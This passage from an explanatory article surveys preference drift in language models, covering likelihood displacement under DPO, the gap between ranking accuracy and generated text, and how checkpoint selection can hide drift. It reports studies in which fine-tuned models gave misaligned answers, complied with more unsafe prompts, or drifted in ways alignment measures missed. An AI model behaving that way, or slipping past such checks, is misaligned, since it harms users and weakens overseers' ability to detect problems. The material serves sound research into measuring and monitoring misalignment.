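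### Three difficult cases

Domain adaptation and training toward rejected responses can both contribute to drift from a single dataset. For example, 90% of a medical dataset might be ordinary answers and 10% responses that earlier raters rejected. A matched run that replaces the rejected responses with ordinary answers shows how much they contributed in that mixture, but their contribution may differ in another. Kaplan's results for Qwen with reasoning on do not support a fixed amount of damage per harmful example. Raising the harmful share from 50% to 75% had almost no effect, while raising it from 75% to 90% lowered the share of acceptable answers by another 7.5 points.

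Training toward rejected responses is also hard to tell from domain adaptation when the domain's proper style resembles those responses. Hospital notes, for example, are brief and impersonal, while raters of a general assistant may have preferred warm, full explanations.

In this case, the three-response calculation gives the opposite result. If the unrelated and rejected responses share a terse style, and 30% of every push on either one therefore passes to the other, training toward the unrelated response makes the margin negative at the eighth step. Ordinary domain data could then produce every sign in the right-hand column of the table, including a one-sided fall that spreads to other subjects and grows as the share of notes increases.

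The notes still count as benign domain data because nobody selected them to oppose the earlier preferences. In practice, it matters which aspect of the preference has changed. If the model still ranks an accurate note above an inaccurate one of the same length and tone, it has probably lost a preference for warmth and detail but kept its preference for accuracy.

A preference objective can oppose an earlier one even when its labels are correct. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, harmlessness training lowered accuracy on the helpfulness pairs from 50% to 38.1%, although neither training set contained pairs from the other with their labels reversed. Reversed labels could also cause such a drop. Accuracy on the harmlessness pairs rose to 67.0% in the same run, which is evidence against reversed labels but not conclusive, because reversed helpfulness labels might also raise harmlessness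 accuracy if the two objectives conflict. Only checking the labels could show that the raters had applied a different standard and that the dataset contained no mistake.

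## What a fall in preference accuracy shows about behaviour

A fall in preference accuracy means that a model now ranks fewer held-out pairs the way the labels do. Anyone who concludes from it that the model also behaves worse relies on four premises:

1. The pairs represent the preferences that matter.
2. The score reveals how the model ranks the two responses.
3. That ranking governs what the model writes.
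4. The held-out pairs have not influenced training or the choice of checkpoint.

If one of them is false, a harmless change can look like damage, or real damage can go unnoticed.

### Whether the pairs represent the preferences that matter

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of 10,000 pairs, not counting those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In HelpSteer2, they disagreed on 24% of 12,000 pairs. Most of the disagreement came from taste or unclear prompts. The preferred amount of detail was a factor in 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively.

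Flips matter less on contested pairs, where people disagree about which response is better. If 1,000 held-out pairs resembled MultiPref, about 390 would be contested, while a 3-point fall in accuracy would be a net loss of 30 pairs. The whole fall could therefore come from contested pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 reduces this problem by leaving out the pairs with the most disagreement.

Length bias raises a different doubt, because raters who favour long answers may be rewarding length instead of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the responses people preferred in clinical comparisons were systematically longer and tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. A model that drifted away from such preferences might give safer advice.

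Length bias varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses a dataset in which chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference too small to explain many of the choices. Longer responses can also be better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the one designed to be better in 99.3% of comparisons, while human judges picked the better one only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer output would have been more accurate than the judges. The researchers reversed which output was longer and had annotators judge the pairs again, but they warn that this does not fully separate length from substance, because rewriting a response to a new length can change its quality.

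According to *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, users may vote without reading both responses carefully and may favour the model that answers faster. The paper still presents the data as useful if researchers take these biases into account.

Preference pairs also become outdated. People's opinions change, as in the survey questions that Son and colleagues used, and a pair from several years ago may contain two answers that no current model would write. A model's preference between two such answers can change without affecting anything a user sees.

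Finally, the pairs may not cover the behaviour that changed. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples made models misbehave in related contexts but hardly anywhere else. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on privacy data, compared with 13% after training on safety data. Broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase in misalignment, and general preference pairs could also miss such a change.

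### Likelihood displacement

Preference training can widen the gap between two responses while making both of them less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even though the preference loss has also fallen. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so the probability the pair loses must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

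Suppose a user makes a dangerous request. The held-out pair is two refusals, and raters preferred the more polite one. The table gives invented probabilities for everything the model might write, before and after two kinds of further training.

| Response | Before | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen refusal | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Rejected refusal | 35% | 2% | 50% |
| Other refusals | 20% | 18% | 4% |
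| Harmful answer | 5% | 60% | 1% |
| Gap in log-probability | 0.13 | 2.30 | −0.11 |
| All refusals | 95% | 40% | 99% |

After training A, the model ranks the pair correctly by a much wider margin but complies with the dangerous request 60% of the time. After training B, it ranks the pair incorrectly, which counts toward drift, even though it refuses more often than before. The gap depends only on the ratio of the first two rows and gives no information about the fourth. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long and individually very improbable, so almost everything a model writes will be something other than the two responses in any given pair.

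*Unintentional Unalignment* produced the effect by training models with DPO on one prompt that called for a one-word answer. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

This happens because a model scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector with an internal vector that represents the text so far. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" favours tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. The remaining direction may fit an unrelated or opposite word better than it fits "No".

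For longer responses, the same analysis gives a measure of similarity called the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, where each group had a different range of scores, and training on higher-scoring groups always produced more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

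The same effect made chat models comply with more unsafe prompts after DPO on data in which more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Although the training favoured refusing, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall.

Those results date from 2024, but researchers still treat displacement as an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for methods like DPO. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences about summaries for four passes over the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. The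 model's win rate against its starting point fell from 51.8% after one pass to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which depends only on the responses in the data. Minimising it is therefore compatible with an objective that penalises changes in probability on those responses but not on any others. Under mild assumptions, an ideal solution to that objective lowers both responses in a pair to at most 37% of their original probability. Their alternative loss holds the model more closely to the reference model whenever a chosen response becomes less probable. With this loss, the win rate stayed near 51% throughout, and only 4.21% of the responses whose probability was falling continued to fall. The main experiment used one model and one dataset, and plain DPO did about as well if training stopped after the first pass through the data.

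Displacement also complicates the choice of baseline. Suppose preference training had the effect of training A, and later fine-tuning on legal documents returned the model to its original state. The gap would shrink from 2.30 to 0.13, which looks like the model losing most of the learned preference, but the refusal rate would recover from 40% to 95%.

### From ranking to generated text

Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training but later moved in opposite directions. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit in larger models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained with DPO and two related methods. Raising the probability of the better responses did not reliably improve the models' answers, nor did widening the gap between the probabilities of better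 and worse responses. Very wide gaps were associated with worse answers. A reward model judged the answers, so the result depends on how well that model reflects human preferences.

Separate reward models show a similar weakness, although they score responses differently. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy on fixed comparisons is necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with how well those models worked in practice, and found rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37. All the values are odd multiples of 1/35, which would be expected if only six models were ranked. With so few models, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance, so these figures do not establish how strongly benchmark rankings are linked to practical performance.

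Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured rankings and generated text on the same prompts. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. For nine prompts on other topics, they compared the mean log-probability per token that each model assigned to a misaligned response and an aligned one. They then had each model write 16 answers per prompt.

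| Training data | Misaligned minus aligned response, per token | Generated answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

The medical and sports models favoured the aligned response slightly on average, yet about four in ten of their answers were misaligned. These results are compatible, since a model that is almost indifferent between two kinds of answer might well produce each of them often. But a researcher could not have predicted the rates from the margins alone. The medical model also wrote both fixed responses, so they may represent the other two models less well.

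Current models show a related gap when they choose between replies instead of scoring them. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether models use a remembered preference only where it is appropriate. It reports a difference between how well models select a suitable reply and how well they produce one in the same situation. It tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Reasoning can separate ranking from behaviour as well, because it hid much of the drift in the written answers of Kaplan's Qwen model.

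### When win rate rises and preference accuracy falls

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, report a case in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In each of four further rounds, the model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 new prompts, and they trained it with DPO on the resulting pairs.

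The methods compared differ in how they create preference pairs. Iterative DPO uses a separate reward model to pick the better response, while SPA uses the model's own implicit reward. Preference feature preservation (PFP), the study's own method, instructs the model to write in particular styles, tones and levels of detail. PFP chooses these features so that their mix matches the mix in the original human preferences, which stops one popular feature, such as depth, from dominating.

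The length-corrected win rate in the table below comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The last column shows whether preference accuracy rose or fell during the further rounds, on the honesty and harmlessness pairs of a test that Anthropic researchers published in 2021.

| Model | Win rate | Average answer length | Accuracy on honesty and harmlessness |
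|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.58% | 901 characters | – |
| First DPO stage | 9.93% | 1,409 characters | Reference model |
| Iterative DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 characters | Fell |
| SPA | 14.23% | 2,412 characters | Fell |
| PFP | 15.24% | 1,187 characters | Rose |

Accuracy on harmlessness and honesty fell substantially under iterative DPO and SPA. The researchers report no such decline for helpfulness, which the test also covers. Under PFP, accuracy rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty, so a higher win rate does not have to mean lower accuracy on these preferences.

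Accuracy here is measured relative to the model after the first DPO stage. SPA's final average of 43.67% therefore means that the gap between the preferred and rejected responses had narrowed on most pairs since that stage, not that SPA ranked most pairs wrongly. For the same reason, the fall in accuracy should be compared with the rise in win rate from 9.93% to 13.13%, since the rest of the gain came before the further rounds began.

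The two tests also measure different qualities. AlpacaEval covers general instructions, so a model could improve on them while becoming less honest or more harmful. The result is therefore good evidence that a win rate can hide preference drift, but weaker evidence that a model can rank answers less accurately without writing worse answers to the same prompts. Researchers would have to rate new answers for honesty and harmlessness to find out whether the lower accuracy affected the models' text.

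### When the held-out pairs influence the result

A team that saves many checkpoints may keep the one with the highest preference accuracy, which makes the reported drift too small. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 59%, and any two of them disagree on 5% of the 1,000 held-out pairs. The highest-scoring one would score about 59.8%, so a true fall of 3 points from 62% would be measured as about 2.2 points. Scoring the selected checkpoint on a second set of pairs removes this bias.

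A second set of the same kind can't help if its pairs differ from the cases that matter. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, gives an example. On its validation set, which contained only weaker models, flexible prediction methods scored up to 0.95 and a simple one scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On stronger models held out for the final test, the simple method scored 0.79 and the flexible ones 0.74 to 0.77, so choosing by validation score would have meant choosing a worse method.

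*Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this concern to repeated changes to a model. It argues that selecting on a measure of alignment does not remove drift that the measure cannot detect.

Choosing between versions of a model by their scores on held-out pairs can hide a decline in qualities the pairs don't measure. Suppose every update lowers two qualities by 1 point on average, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the pairs measure only one of them. For each update, the team trains ten versions and keeps the one that scores best on the pairs. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the measured quality rises by about 0.5 points per update while the unmeasured one still falls by 1. After ten updates, the team sees a gain of about 5 points, but the unmeasured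 quality has fallen by 10 on average.

If changes in the two qualities have a correlation of 0.5, the hidden loss over ten updates shrinks to about 2 points, and above 0.65 it disappears. The example also assumes that updates tend to harm the hidden quality. If they were equally likely to improve it, ten updates would typically move it by about 3 points in either direction.

The commenter who blamed bad behaviour on the goal that developers train for, rather than on drift, partly disputed this assumption. If the commenter is right, developers could correct the goal instead of looking for better measures. Stable accuracy would still not show that behaviour is stable, because a badly chosen training goal can also cause changes that the preference pairs do not detect.

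### What the metric does well

Preference accuracy takes little compute to measure. A model can score all the tokens of a fixed response in a single pass, but it has to generate a new response one token at a time. A team can therefore measure accuracy at every checkpoint and see when a change began. Measuring the same model on the same pairs always gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences.

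Tests that use a judge are noisier. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds, SPA's win rate was 14.23%, 12.58% and 12.64%. That 1.65-point range is wider than the 1.1-point difference between SPA and iterative DPO in their main results. Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree, and that they penalise models for asking the user to clarify a vague request.

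Log-probabilities can also reveal changes in the probability of answers too rare to appear in a sample. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a hundred generated answers will probably not include it. But its log-probability will have risen by 4.6, which is easy to detect if the answer is among the held-out responses.

These strengths make preference accuracy a good warning sign. When it falls, a team can see which checkpoints and which kinds of pair to examine, and wastes little effort if the fall turns out to be harmless.

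### Measurements that different claims require

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that anyone making a claim about alignment should state the level at which the evidence was collected, from the model alone up to its use in deployment. The table lists the evidence that each claim about preference drift needs in addition to preference accuracy.

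| Claim | Additional measurements |
|---|---|
| The model agrees less with these labels | Baseline accuracy, flips in both directions |
| People would notice the difference | Agreement among raters on the flipped pairs, results for pairs of equal length |
| The model has become less likely to give the chosen responses | Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, reported separately |
| The model writes worse answers | New answers from both checkpoints to the same prompts, judged without knowing which is which |
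| The model has become less safe | New answers to unsafe requests, including some close to the subject of the training data |
| A particular dataset caused the change | A matched run on clean data, several seeds |
| The deployed product has become worse | Tests with users, and with the instructions and tools that the product adds |

Tests of new answers should use the settings in which people will use the model, including any reasoning before the answer. Measurements of internal representations tracked behaviour in Elcock and colleagues' experiments, but can't replace these tests.

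Small tests of generated answers can also miss real changes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) has the model answer each test prompt once at every checkpoint, and a language model judges whether the answers are aligned and coherent. It calls a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the answers are misaligned, a threshold chosen on separate calibration data. With 72 answers, that means at least five misaligned ones. A checkpoint that gives misaligned answers 8% of the time would pass about 31% of such tests by producing four or fewer. A team that sees preference accuracy fall at a checkpoint could generate several hundred answers there and keep the smaller test for the others.
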